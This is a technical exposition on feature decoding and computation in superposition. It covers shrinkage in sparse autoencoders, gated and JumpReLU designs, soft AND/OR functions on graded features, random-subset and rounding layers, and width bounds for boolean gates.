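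The jump makes hard thresholding unstable near the cut-off. With b = 0.2, a read-off of 0.199 gives 0 and a read-off of 0.201 gives 0.201. In the previous section's example with uniform strengths and 1,000 dimensions, interference had a standard deviation of 0.063 and the cut-off was 0.29. A feature with a strength of exactly 0.29 would be set to 0 on half of all inputs and average about 0.34 on the other half. Its output therefore has a standard deviation of 0.17, nearly three times that of the interference. With soft thresholding, the output's standard deviation is about 0.05 even after rescaling, because values just above the cut-off come out close to zero.

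All three methods use at least one ReLU per feature. A layer with more features than neurons has too few ReLUs for this, so the comparison applies more directly to decoders that have a unit for every feature, such as the output of the storage model.

### Shrinkage in sparse autoencoders

Researchers build decoders of this kind to look for features in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes a read-off for each direction, adds a bias and applies an activation function. Researchers call the resulting units latents and treat each one as a candidate feature of the model. The autoencoder's decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds up the results.

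Early sparse autoencoders for language models used a ReLU and were trained to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, equal to λ times the sum of all latent values. The penalty keeps most latents at zero, but it also lowers the values of active ones, an effect known as shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) illustrates this with a single latent of value f. If the true strength is 1 and λ = 1, minimising (1 − f)² + f gives f = 1/2, even though f = 1 would give perfect reconstruction.

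For any strength x, the best value is x − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. The L1 penalty therefore produces soft thresholding with a cut-off at λ/2. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) had already described a ReLU with an encoder bias as this kind of shrinking function for positive values.

To measure shrinkage, Rajamanoharan and colleagues calculated the number γ that an autoencoder's reconstructions should be divided by to minimise their squared error. A value below 1 means the reconstructions are too small. For one set of attention outputs in Gemma-7B, a language model from Google, γ ranged from 0.72 when about 11 latents were active on average to 0.90 when about 330 were. At 0.72, the reconstructions would have to be about 40% larger to minimise the error. At some other places in the model, a few runs gave values well above 1, which the L1 penalty can't explain.

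*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests shrinkage more directly. The experiment kept each autoencoder's choice of active latents fixed on a batch of held-out data and found the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. With an L1 autoencoder, this closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the strengths by nearly a quarter on average. It also improved a TopK autoencoder, which keeps the K largest read-offs on each input and has no L1 penalty, but the average strength didn't change. According to the paper, shrinkage affects any work that ranks features by strength or compares strengths between inputs.

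### Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders

A ReLU's cut-off determines whether a feature counts as present and is also the point from which the ReLU measures the feature's strength. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show the problem with an artificial feature whose read-offs are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when it is absent and mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 when it is present. A cut-off at 0 lets through half of the absent cases. A cut-off at 1 reduces this to 16%, but the ReLU then measures strength from 1. Doubling the output restores the average of 2, but a read-off of 1.5 becomes 1 and a read-off of 2.5 becomes 3. In 2024, researchers developed several designs that separate the decision about whether a feature is present from the estimate of its strength.

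The gated autoencoder has two paths. One determines which latents are active, and the other estimates their strengths. The L1 penalty applies only to the first path. Both paths read along the same directions but can have different scales and biases. The encoder outputs m(z − c) if the read-off z is above a cut-off t, and 0 otherwise. Here m is a scale, and c is the value of z from which the encoder measures strength. Soft thresholding is the case c = t, and hard thresholding is the case c = 0 and m = 1.

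The on/off decision has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't train it directly. The penalty therefore acts on the positive part of the first path's read-offs, and an additional loss term trains these values to reconstruct the activations too.

The gated version's γ stayed between 0.99 and 1.04 on the same attention outputs where the L1 version's γ was between 0.72 and 0.90. At many places in the models the researchers tested, gated autoencoders also needed only half as many active latents to reconstruct equally well. Correcting the strengths explains only a small part of this gain. When the researchers froze an ordinary autoencoder trained on a one-layer language model and learned a new scale and shift for each latent, the shrinkage disappeared but most of the performance gap remained. They concluded that gated training also finds better directions.

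This need not conflict with the 91% in the 2026 experiment, because the two corrections were different. The earlier one applied the same scale and shift to a latent on every input. The later one chose new strengths for each input and could also compensate for interference between the latents.

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) replaced the two paths with a single activation function, the JumpReLU, which applies hard thresholding with a separate learned cut-off θ for each latent. Training uses an L0 penalty instead of L1, adding λ to the loss for every active latent regardless of its strength. For a single latent without interference, leaving out a feature of strength x adds x² to the loss as reconstruction error, while including it adds λ. The best cut-off is therefore √λ, and values above it do not need to be reduced.

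A tiny change in θ usually leaves the loss on a given input unchanged, so that loss doesn't indicate which way to adjust θ in training. The researchers estimated how the average loss over many inputs would change, using only the read-offs within a narrow window around θ. They tested the method on three layers of a later model, Gemma 2 9B, with autoencoders of about 131,000 latents. For a given number of active latents, JumpReLU reconstructed the activations better than gated autoencoders and at least as well as TopK.

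These designs also have the instability of hard thresholding. The gated paper notes that the jump causes problems for integrated gradients, a method that estimates a unit's effect by adding up small changes along a path. A JumpReLU latent also can't take any value between 0 and its threshold θ, so a plot of its values will have a gap there even if the underlying feature is sometimes weak.

### A two-sided noise filter

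ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders discard all negative read-offs. Hänni and colleagues question this in an appendix. If features are ε-linearly represented, errors can have either sign but are always smaller than ε, so a decoder should remove only values in that range. They propose the filter

NF_ε(x) = x if |x| > ε, and 0 if |x| ≤ ε,

or, as an alternative, keeping only the k largest positive and k largest negative read-offs. With ReLUs, the filter takes four units per feature to approximate, two for each sign.

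Their theory covers only boolean features, but this filter would suit graded and signed ones better. It preserves the strengths of active features, though it also leaves in place interference on them that clipping would remove. As suggestive evidence, they cite early results from gated autoencoders and from ProLU, a form of one-sided hard thresholding. Those experiments support using a jump, but they don't test whether keeping negative values helps.

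*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses that question with a two-sided activation function called Bi-Jump-ReLU, which lets one latent, rather than two, represent a pair of opposite properties. The paper describes gated training, learned thresholds and selection of a fixed number of latents as the recent alternatives to the L1 design. It also discusses BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch rather than the number on each input.

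## AND and OR on graded inputs

A neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1) gives exactly AND when x and y are 0 or 1. When x and y can take any value from 0 to 1, logicians call this function the Łukasiewicz conjunction. It is one of many soft ANDs, which are functions of graded inputs that agree with AND whenever the inputs are 0 or 1. Two other common soft ANDs are the product xy and the minimum min(x, y).

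### Three soft ANDs and their ORs

Each of these soft ANDs has a matching soft OR, equal to x + y minus the AND. The following table compares them when both features have strength 0.6.

| Version | AND | Value at (0.6, 0.6) | OR | Value at (0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | ReLU(x + y − 1) | 0.2 | min(1, x + y) | 1 |
| Product | xy | 0.36 | x + y − xy | 0.84 |
| Minimum | min(x, y) | 0.6 | max(x, y) | 0.6 |

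If x and y are the probabilities of two events, the three ANDs are possible values of the probability that both events happen. ReLU(x + y − 1) is the smallest possible value, min(x, y) is the largest, and xy is the value if the events are independent. The ORs are the corresponding probabilities that at least one event happens.

If x and y are intensities, min(x, y) is the degree to which both features are present. The product scales one feature's intensity by the other's. With the Łukasiewicz AND, a strong feature can make up for a weak one, so intensities of 1 and 0.2 give the same output as two intensities of 0.6.

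The ANDs also scale differently. Halving both inputs halves the minimum and divides the product by four. The Łukasiewicz AND has no fixed scaling rule, giving 0.2 at (0.6, 0.6) but 0 at (0.3, 0.3). Among the ORs, only the maximum always scales in proportion to its inputs, although min(1, x + y) does so until it reaches 1.

These differences grow when a network combines many features. For ten features at strength 0.9, the minimum is 0.9, the product is 0.35, and the Łukasiewicz AND is 0. Even a single AND can widen the range of strengths that the next layer receives. If two inputs lie between 0.6 and 1, the Łukasiewicz output lies between 0.2 and 1, so the dynamic range rises from 1.7 to 5. It rises to 2.8 for the product and stays at 1.7 for the minimum.

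The value of a Boolean formula built from ANDs also depends on which version of AND is used when the inputs are graded. For boolean features, "exactly one of x and y" is x + y − 2(x AND y). At (0.6, 0.6), this expression gives 0.8 with the Łukasiewicz AND, 0.48 with the product and 0 with the minimum.

A network can compute the minimum or maximum of two non-negative strengths with two ReLUs, because min(x, y) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − y) and max(x, y) = ReLU(y) + ReLU(x − y). No finite number of ReLUs computes xy exactly, since a sum of ReLUs is made of flat pieces and the product is curved. A network can approximate the product by writing xy as ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)² and replacing each square with short straight segments. Eleven ReLUs are enough for an error of at most 0.01.

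ReLU networks can compute every formula of Łukasiewicz's logic, because each formula is a combination of the negation 1 − x and the conjunction ReLU(x + y − 1). Robert McNaughton proved in 1951 that these formulas define exactly the continuous functions from [0, 1]ⁿ to [0, 1] that consist of finitely many linear pieces with whole-number coefficients. A ReLU network with whole-number weights and biases therefore corresponds to a formula if its output stays between 0 and 1. The formulas can express the minimum and maximum, but not the product.

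### When the AND neuron fires without a pair

The neuron ReLU(x + y − 1) adds its inputs, so one large strength can produce the same output as two moderate ones. For example, a single feature at strength 2 makes the neuron output 1, as do two features at strength 1. Rescaling all strengths so that the maximum is 1 prevents this, but it also makes typical strengths smaller, so more pairs have a sum below the neuron's threshold.

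A second kind of error occurs when a neuron reads more than two features, as some must if a layer has fewer neurons than pairs of features. Three features at strength 0.5 make the neuron output 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, although any two of them alone would give 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. Twelve features at strength 0.1 would also make such a neuron fire.

### The minimum strength for a single threshold unit

Suppose a network only has to detect whether both features are present, at any strength. If active strengths lie between a and 1, a single threshold unit can do this only when a is greater than 1/2.

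To prove it, let the unit fire when ux + vy > t, for any weights u and v and any threshold t. It must not fire on the empty input, so t ≥ 0. It must not fire when either feature is alone at full strength, so u ≤ t and v ≤ t. It must fire when both features are at their weakest, so a(u + v) > t. Combining these conditions gives

2at ≥ a(u + v) > t,

which requires a > 1/2. Conversely, if a > 1/2, the unit that fires when x + y > 1 is always right, since a single feature never exceeds 1 and two features always add up to at least 2a.

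The dynamic range must therefore be below 2. The same argument for an AND of n features gives a > (n − 1)/n, so an AND of ten features requires strengths above 0.9. An OR works for any positive a, because the threshold only has to lie between 0 and a.

Interference raises the minimum value of a. If each read-off has an error of up to ε, the read-offs for two weak features may sum to as little as 2a − 2ε, and those for one strong feature and one inactive feature may sum to as much as 1 + 2ε. A unit with equal weights therefore needs a > 1/2 + 2ε to separate the two cases.

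If the two features have different dynamic ranges, the condition is that the reciprocals of their ranges add up to more than 1. A boolean feature has a range of 1, so a threshold unit can combine it with a graded feature of any range. If x is boolean and y is graded, the neuron ReLU(x + y − 1) is an exact gate. Like the product and the minimum, it outputs y when x is 1 and 0 when x is 0.

The limit of 1/2 applies to one threshold unit. Three ReLUs can detect a pair for any positive a:

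[ReLU(x + y − a) − ReLU(x − a) − ReLU(y − a)] / a.

If both features are active, all three ReLUs are in their linear range, the strengths cancel and the result is 1. If only x is active, the first two terms cancel and the third is 0. This also holds for strengths above 1, so a single feature of strength 2 causes no error. However, dividing by a amplifies any interference, by a factor of five if a = 0.2.

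### The random-subset layer

The first theorem of Hänni and colleagues shows how a layer can compute the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than one per pair. For 100,000 features, one neuron per pair would require five billion neurons. The layer's inputs are boolean and not yet in superposition, so each feature has its own input line.

Each of the layer's d neurons takes input from a random subset of the features that includes each feature with probability p = (ln m)²/√d. The weights are 1 and the bias is −1, so a neuron outputs the number of active features in its subset minus 1, or 0 if there are none. To read the AND of features i and j, one averages the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both, of which there are about p²d = (ln m)⁴.

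The neurons that read i and j also read other features, and these cause the errors:

- If i and j are both active, each of these neurons outputs 1 plus the number of other active features in its subset.
- If only one of them is active, a neuron outputs the number of other active features in its subset, which is usually 0.
- If neither is active, a neuron outputs something only if its subset contains at least two other active features.

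When at least one of the two features is active, the error comes from neurons that contain another active feature. Hänni and colleagues bound this error by a multiple of k²(ln m)²/√d, where k is the number of active features. When neither of the two features is active, an error requires two coincidences, and they bound it by a multiple of k³(ln m)⁴/d. For fixed k, a width of order (ln m)⁸/ε² keeps all errors below ε, except with negligible probability.

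The theorem describes what happens as m grows, and its formulas don't suit ordinary sizes. For 100,000 features, the formula for p gives a probability above 1 unless the layer has at least 17,600 neurons. If we instead choose p = 0.05 directly and use 40,000 neurons, each neuron reads about 5,000 features and each pair of features shares about 100 neurons. With four features active, the average read-off is 1.10 for a pair with both features active, 0.15 for a pair with one active and 0.01 for a pair with neither.

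A second theorem covers inputs that are already in superposition. The layer replaces each input with a read-off, and a width of order √m/ε² is enough, up to logarithmic factors, although the paper's abstract gives m^(2/3) for this case. The layer needs more neurons here because each one sums the read-offs of its whole subset, including the interference on thousands of inactive features.

### The same layer with graded strengths

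Hänni and colleagues prove these results only for boolean features, but their error argument extends to strengths between 0 and 1. A neuron that reads both i and j outputs ReLU(x + y + Z − 1), where x and y are the strengths of the two features and Z is the total strength of the other active features in its subset. In most neurons Z is 0, and the output is the Łukasiewicz AND. In the others, Z raises the output by at most Z, because a ReLU never grows faster than its input. The expected read-off is therefore at least ReLU(x + y − 1), and exceeds it by at most p times the total strength of the other active features. This bound is no larger than the one for boolean features, so the same width is enough to compute the Łukasiewicz AND of every pair.

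Whether this is useful depends on how strong the features are. The table below gives the average read-offs for the 40,000-neuron layer when all four active features are equally strong.

| Strength | Both features active | One active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

At strength 0.4, the layer hardly detects pairs. If strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, half of the pairs that are present have strengths that add up to less than 1, so their Łukasiewicz AND is 0.

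When active features have unequal strengths, the read-off for a pair with both features active can be lower than the read-off for a pair with only one active. Suppose four features are active, two at strength 0.5 and two at strength 1. The read-off for the two weaker features is about 0.10. On another input, with all four active features at full strength, the read-off is 0.15 for a pair with only one active feature. A threshold low enough to detect the weak pair would give a false detection on the second input.

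Averaging over a pair's neurons makes some errors of the AND neuron much smaller. Three features at strength 0.5 make a neuron fire if it reads all three, but only about 5% of a pair's neurons read any given third feature. A single feature of strength 2 causes much larger errors, because it raises the output of every neuron that reads it to at least 1. All 99,999 pairs that include this feature then appear to be present.

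The formula with three ReLUs can fix this within the same layer. It requires a bias of −a instead of −1 and a different read-off, which the paper does not consider. For features i and j, take the average output of the neurons that read both, subtract the averages for those that read only i and only j, and add the average for those that read neither. If either feature is absent, the four terms cancel on average, whatever the strengths of the other features. If both are present, neurons without other active features contribute a, and the contributions of the rest cancel. The expected read-off is then

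a(1 − p)^(k−2),

which doesn't depend on any of the strengths. With four active features and p = 0.05, it is 0.90a.

After division by a, this read-off averages about 0.9 for every pair that is present and 0 for every other pair. It still varies randomly around these averages, because the smallest group contains only about 100 neurons. When three other features are active at full strength, the standard deviation is about 0.08 for a = 0.5 and 0.19 for a = 0.2. Keeping the precision constant as a falls takes about 1/a² times as many neurons.

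### Random weights compute a product

Hänni and colleagues also show that a layer doesn't need a special design to represent ANDs. One can read off the AND of each pair of inputs from any wide enough layer whose weights are random draws from a normal distribution and whose biases are zero. The construction is easier to understand with an activation function that squares its input than with a ReLU.

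Consider one neuron and two features with strengths x and y. The neuron's input is gx + hy + z, where g and h are its random weights along the two feature directions and z comes from all the other features. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, g, h and z are nearly independent. The read-off multiplies each neuron's output by gh and averages over neurons. After squaring, the output is

(gx + hy + z)² = g²x² + h²y² + z² + 2gh·xy + 2gz·x + 2hz·y.

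After multiplying by gh, every term except the fourth contains an odd power of g or h and so averages to zero. With weights of variance 1, the fourth term averages to 2xy. Half the average read-off is therefore xy, the product AND, for strengths of any size and for signed features.

With a ReLU, the same read-off averages to

xy / (√(2π)·‖a‖),

where ‖a‖ is the length of the activation vector. This graded formula does not appear in the paper, but it follows from integrating by parts over g and over h, using the fact that the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Hänni and colleagues use only the sign of gh in their proof and remark that the full product gh would also work. With signs, the average is about 0.25xy/N if x and y are small compared with N, the length of the part of the activation vector that comes from the other active features.

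The ReLU layer therefore computes a product divided by a length that depends on everything else in the input. If we leave out the constant √(2π), a pair at full strength gives 0.71 when no other feature is active. With ten others at full strength, it gives 0.29, and adding one more feature of strength 10 reduces this to 0.09. A pair at strength 0.6 gives 0.42 when no other feature is active. No fixed threshold or rescaling can recover xy from these values.

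An absent feature causes no error on average. If y = 0, the neuron's output doesn't depend on h, and positive and negative values of h cancel in the read-off. This step of the boolean proof applies unchanged to graded features.

Random weights make these read-offs possible, so finding an AND with a linear probe isn't good evidence that a network uses it. Hänni and colleagues give this warning about probes in general.

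### Keeping the length constant

Hänni and colleagues put a small network called a norm balancer before the random layer to remove the dependence on length. They needed it because the number of active boolean features can vary between inputs. With graded features, the length varies even when that number stays the same.

The balancer passes the activation vector a through random ReLUs and adds up their outputs to get a number nearly proportional to the vector's length, ‖a‖. A second set of ReLUs uses this number to approximate √(L² − ‖a‖²), where L is a target length at least as large as that of any input. The balancer then adds a vector of this approximate length in a fixed random direction. This direction is nearly perpendicular to the activation vector, so by Pythagoras' theorem the new length is close to L. It is also nearly perpendicular to the feature directions, so the values read off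 along them hardly change.

The proof assumes only that the activation vector is no longer than L, so it also covers graded features. After balancing, the random layer's read-off averages xy times a known constant. The balancer deepens the construction from one layer to three. Hänni and colleagues think trained networks may plausibly share properties with their other constructions, but they do not claim this for the balancer.

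RMSNorm also gives every activation vector the same length, but it does so by rescaling the features themselves. The read-off is then proportional to xy/‖a‖², so other active features reduce it more than they do without normalisation.

A balanced layer is still inaccurate for weak pairs. Scaled to equal xy on average, the read-off has a standard deviation of about L²√(π/d). For L² = 12, which allows for twelve active features at full strength, a standard deviation of 0.1 requires about 45,000 neurons. Two features at half strength have a product of only 0.25, so measuring it with the same relative precision requires 16 times as many neurons. The number of neurons needed grows as 1/a⁴ for two features of strength a. A single feature of strength 10 would raise L² from 12 to at least 112 and multiply the number needed by 87, even for pairs that don't include that feature.

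### Exact widths for boolean gates

Besides neurons for computing ANDs, a network needs enough dimensions to store the features it reads. Li and colleagues study how many dimensions the stored activation vector needs when the number of neurons is unlimited, so their widths are not directly comparable with those of Hänni and colleagues. Shi and colleagues note that bounds in this field that appear to conflict often assume different decoders, distributions of feature values or permitted errors.

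In the model of Li and colleagues, m boolean features have random directions in d dimensions, and k randomly chosen features are active. Each pair of features has its own threshold unit, which adds their two read-offs and fires if the sum exceeds a bias θ. Without interference, the sum is 0, 1 or 2, so θ must lie between 1 and 2 for the unit to compute AND.

They derive the width at which these units become reliable when k and m/k are large, under two requirements. The first is that every unit gives the right answer with probability approaching 1, and the second, which is stricter, is that the expected number of wrong answers approaches 0. That number can be large even when errors are very rare, because one unusually large read-off can affect many pairs at once. The following table gives the widths from their formulas for m = k⁴, in multiples of k ln k.

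| Task | Bias | All answers correct | Expected errors near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover every feature | Best | 18 | 18 |
| AND of every pair | Best | 50 | 53 |
| AND of every pair | 3/2 | 72 | 80 |
| OR of every pair | Best | 98 | 103 |

The widths in the first column follow from the most extreme read-offs. The largest interference among n features is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations. With m = k⁴, it is therefore twice as large among the inactive features (2 units) as among the k active ones (1 unit). To recover every feature, the bias must separate the smallest active read-off from the largest inactive one, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 units. For ANDs, it must separate the sum of the two smallest active read-offs from the sum of the largest active one and the largest inactive one, which takes 2 + 3 = 5 units. ORs take 7 units, because three of the four extreme read-offs belong to inactive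 features. The width is proportional to the square of these numbers, which gives 18, 50 and 98.

Simulations with k = 1,024 confirm how much the bias matters. At 1.35 times the predicted width for ANDs, a bias close to the best one gave all correct answers in 3,984 of 4,096 trials, while a bias of 3/2 did so in only 2. At 0.6 times that width, the units recovered every feature in 4,056 trials but never computed all the ANDs correctly in any trial, whatever the bias.

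Storing the results for a later layer takes even more dimensions, because k active features form k(k − 1)/2 active pairs. For 12 active features out of 100,000, the formulas give about 1,600 dimensions for computing all the ANDs and about 6,000 for storing them along random directions. These figures are rough because the formulas hold for large k.

### Margins when strengths vary

If active features have strengths between a and 1, the sum for a pair can be as high as 1 with one feature active and as low as 2a with both active, even without interference. The gap between these sums is 2a − 1, compared with 1 for on/off features. It disappears at a = 1/2, which agrees with the proof for a single threshold unit. Recovery and OR only require separating 0 from values of at least a, so their gap is a, which is always positive.

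The necessary width is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. Li and colleagues do not make this extension, but applying it to their formulas gives widths sufficient for graded features, because strengths of at most 1 cause no more interference than boolean features do. The table below gives these widths for m = k⁴, in multiples of k ln k and with the best bias.

| Weakest active strength | Recover every feature | AND of every pair | OR of every pair |
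|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 50 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 78 | 121 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 200 | 174 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 1,250 | 272 |
| 0.5 | 72 | Impossible | 392 |
| 0.2 | 450 | Impossible | 2,450 |

"Impossible" here means that no fixed bias works for every combination of strengths. A bias chosen separately for each input could do better. Li and colleagues give an exact test for whether such a bias exists, and it applies to any stored vector, including one with graded features. Without interference, a suitable bias exists exactly when the input's two weakest active features add up to more than its strongest one. If the k active features have strengths uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of this is 1/2^(k−2). That is 1/2 for three active features and about one in a thousand for twelve, so adjusting the bias helps very little.

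Strong features that the units don't read mask weaker ones here, as in the earlier example with a feature of strength 10. Li and colleagues show that unrelated content with squared length v² multiplies every width by 1 + v²/k.

Recovering each feature first and then combining the results avoids the limit of 1/2. At m = k⁴, it also needs fewer dimensions than computing the ANDs directly, even for boolean features. But it requires an extra layer, because the network has to turn each strength into 0 or 1 with one non-linear step before it can apply the AND, which is also non-linear. This layer needs a unit for every feature, so it has more units than the activation vector has dimensions. If the network then compresses the results into d dimensions again, they interfere with each other, and the network may need more layers to correct the errors. The random-subset layer with the bias −a avoids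 the separate detection step, but it needs many more neurons when a is small.

Both methods discard the strengths. A network that needs them later, for example to compute min(x, y), has to carry them forward separately.

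## Rounding, depth and capacity bounds

The constructions in the previous section compute a single layer of ANDs. A deep network feeds each layer's results, including their errors, to the next layer. Rounding values back to 0 or 1 between computing steps removes the errors from boolean features but destroys graded strengths.

### How errors grow from layer to layer

Some of the error growth comes from the logic itself. The neuron ReLU(x + y − 1), which computes AND, adds the errors of its two inputs, so inputs that are each wrong by 0.01 can make the output wrong by 0.02. In a tree of these ANDs ten layers deep, the error can reach about 10, though it is typically about 0.32 if the input errors are independent. The minimum of x and y doesn't amplify errors, because its error is never larger than the larger of the two input errors.

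Superposition can increase the error by a much larger factor. Suppose a layer reads all m features along their directions and writes each result along a new direction for the next layer. With k features active at full strength, the interference on each inactive feature has variance k/d. This is small, but nearly m features are inactive, so the noise in the new vector has a squared length of about mk/d, while the active features contribute only about k. When the next layer reads a feature, this noise has a standard deviation of √(mk)/d, which is √(m/d) times the original interference. With 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and twelve active, the error grows from 0.11 to 1.1 in one step, and active features can no longer be reliably distinguished from inactive ones. A layer can avoid this by passing its activations on unchanged, but then it computes nothing new.

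Choosing better read-offs hardly reduces overlap. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, show that the average squared overlap is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)) for any set of linear read-offs that return each feature at its full value. This extends the earlier bound, which covered only read-offs along the features' own directions. With the best read-offs, random directions came within 0.05% of this minimum in all their tests. In 40 released decoder matrices, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders, they found squared overlaps between 0.6% and 20% above the minimum.

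Borobia and colleagues point out that every on/off decision can be correct after thresholding, even though the read-offs are inexact. Applying thresholds at each stage can therefore remove the interference that linear read-offs would carry into the next stage.

### The rounding layer

A layer in superposition has too few neurons to round each feature separately. Hänni and colleagues get around this by rounding the neurons. Their error-correcting layer works in three steps:

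1. It reads every feature from the activation vector.
2. It writes each read-off to a random set of about √(d/k) neurons, with a random sign for each connection.
3. It rounds the total in each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

The first two steps are both linear, so one d × d weight matrix can perform them together, without a separate unit for each feature. The third step uses the function

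r(x) = 3(ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)),

which is 0 up to 1/3, rises with slope 3, and is 1 from 2/3 upwards. Shifted and mirrored copies of r add up to a staircase with flat steps at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. This takes eight ReLUs per neuron.

If all features are boolean, the correct total in a neuron is a whole number, and the staircase restores it whenever the error is below 1/3. Most neurons receive at most one active feature. The range from −2 to 2 is wide enough for two, and three or more rarely occur in the same neuron. After rounding, the activation vector is almost exactly a sum of the new feature directions. The remaining read-off error is the ordinary interference between these directions, which is of order √(k/d) up to a logarithmic factor. It doesn't depend on the size of the earlier errors, as long as they were small enough for the rounding to work.

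To see how small they must be, suppose that each read-off has an error of up to ε. A neuron adds up the read-offs of about m/√(kd) features. Their errors have random signs, so the error in the total is about

ε · (m/√(kd))^(1/2).

This must stay below 1/3, so the layer tolerates read-off errors up to order (kd)^(1/4)/m^(1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper's theorem states a limit stricter by a factor of √k.

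A rounding layer is useful in a deep network only if its output errors are small enough for another rounding layer to correct. Setting the error ε to √(k/d) gives a necessary width of order m^(2/3)k^(1/3). An AND layer between two rounding layers raises the error to order k/√d, because k active features can form about k² active pairs. This raises the necessary width to order m^(2/3)k.

In their Theorem 8, Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with rounding layers to emulate boolean circuits with m gates in each layer and any depth L up to a power of m. The network has width m^(2/3)k², up to logarithmic factors, and depth 2L. It is accurate on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which at most k values are active at any stage. The exponent 2/3 in the paper's abstract therefore comes from the repeated correction, since a single AND layer needs only about √m neurons.

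The rounding layer saves neurons only when the number of features is very large. With twelve active features and a safety margin of 4.6 standard deviations in every neuron, as in the earlier examples, the formula gives about 163,000 neurons for 100,000 features, which is more than one neuron per feature. The layer starts to save neurons at about 435,000 features, and for a hundred million it needs about 16 million. A smaller margin would lower these figures and could be tolerated, because a few wrongly rounded neurons do little harm when each feature is spread over many.

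### What rounding does to graded strengths

The following table shows what happens to a graded feature when a network applies r repeatedly, assuming no interference.

| Initial strength | After 1 rounding | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 1 |
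| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each rounding triples a strength's distance from 0.5 until the value reaches 0 or 1. If strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a third remain strictly between those values after one rounding, and 0.4% after five. A strength of exactly 0.5 would stay there in theory, but in practice interference would push it to one side and later roundings would amplify the difference. The network thus turns a graded feature into a boolean that indicates whether the strength was above 0.5. It also responds very little to small changes in a feature already close to 0 or 1, a pattern researchers have looked for in language models.

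If strengths are continuous and read-offs can be wrong by up to ε in either direction, no function of the read-off can always reduce the error to less than ε. A read-off of 0.5, for example, could come from a true strength of 0.5 − ε or 0.5 + ε. These are 2ε apart, so no corrected value can be less than ε from both. Correction therefore requires gaps of more than 2ε between the permitted values. A decoder that uses the whole activation vector, such as the lasso, can still reduce interference on continuous features, but a single layer can't carry out the long optimisation this requires.

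The staircase also preserves one value above 1. A feature of strength 2 stays at 2 if it doesn't share its neurons with other active features, while a feature of strength 10 falls to 2. With more steps, the same layer could preserve more values.

### A fixed number of levels

A compromise between boolean and continuous features is to allow q evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for q = 5. Neighbouring values are 1/(q − 1) apart, and a staircase like the one above tolerates errors of up to a third of that distance. Since the error of a single read-off is of order √(k/d), the required width d grows as (q − 1)².

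Hänni and colleagues consider only two levels, but their error formula extends to q levels and gives a lower exponent. If the read-off error is √(k/d), the error in a neuron's total is about m^(1/2)k^(1/4)/d^(3/4). Keeping this below a fixed fraction of 1/(q − 1) takes a width of order

(q − 1)^(4/3) · m^(2/3) · k^(1/3).

The exponent is 4/3 instead of 2 because widening the layer makes each read-off more accurate and also reduces the number of read-offs that each neuron adds up.

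The necessary width is already large at two levels, so the layer must be wide even with the lower exponent. The table below compares the two formulas for a hundred million features, with twelve active at full strength and a margin of 4.6 standard deviations.

| Levels | Width for a single read-off | Width for the rounding layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,300 | 16 million |
| 3 | 9,100 | 41 million |
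| 4 | 21,000 | 71 million |
| 5 | 37,000 | 104 million |
| 11 | 229,000 | 352 million |

With five or more levels, the rounding layer would be wider than the number of features. It saves width only above a threshold number of features, which grows as (q − 1)⁴, from 435,000 for two levels to more than four billion for eleven. The staircase also gets longer with more levels, and needs 8(q − 1) ReLUs per neuron if it leaves room for two features at full strength in the same neuron.

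The computing steps between the rounding layers also have to produce permitted levels. The minimum, the maximum and the Łukasiewicz AND always do so when their inputs are permitted levels, but the product generally doesn't. For example, 0.3 times 0.7 is 0.21, which the next rounding layer changes to 0.2 if there are eleven levels. A network that computes products would therefore introduce new errors at every rounding, even without interference.

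### Lower and upper bounds for boolean tasks

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, ask how small a network can be if both its inputs and outputs are in superposition. The network receives m boolean features and must compute a given list of m′ ANDs, each of two features.

The lower bound comes from counting the possible lists of ANDs. Networks of the same design need different parameters to compute different lists, so the parameters need enough bits to tell all the lists apart. With 100,000 features, specifying one pair takes about 32 bits, so a list of 100,000 ANDs takes about 3.2 million bits. If the network stores them in one square matrix with 8 bits per weight, it needs at least 635 neurons.

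In general, computing m′ features requires at least order m′ ln m′ bits of parameters. If the weight matrices are square and the number of layers and bits per weight are fixed, the network needs at least order √(m′ ln m′) neurons. Such a network with width d can therefore compute at most about d²/ln d features, although a layer of that width can store exponentially many. The bound holds for any activation function, even when inputs have only two active features.

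The bound also holds if the network may fail on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. To show this, Adler and Shavit select a large set of lists, any two of which give different outputs on many inputs. The same network can't be right on most inputs for two of these lists, so each list still needs its own parameters.

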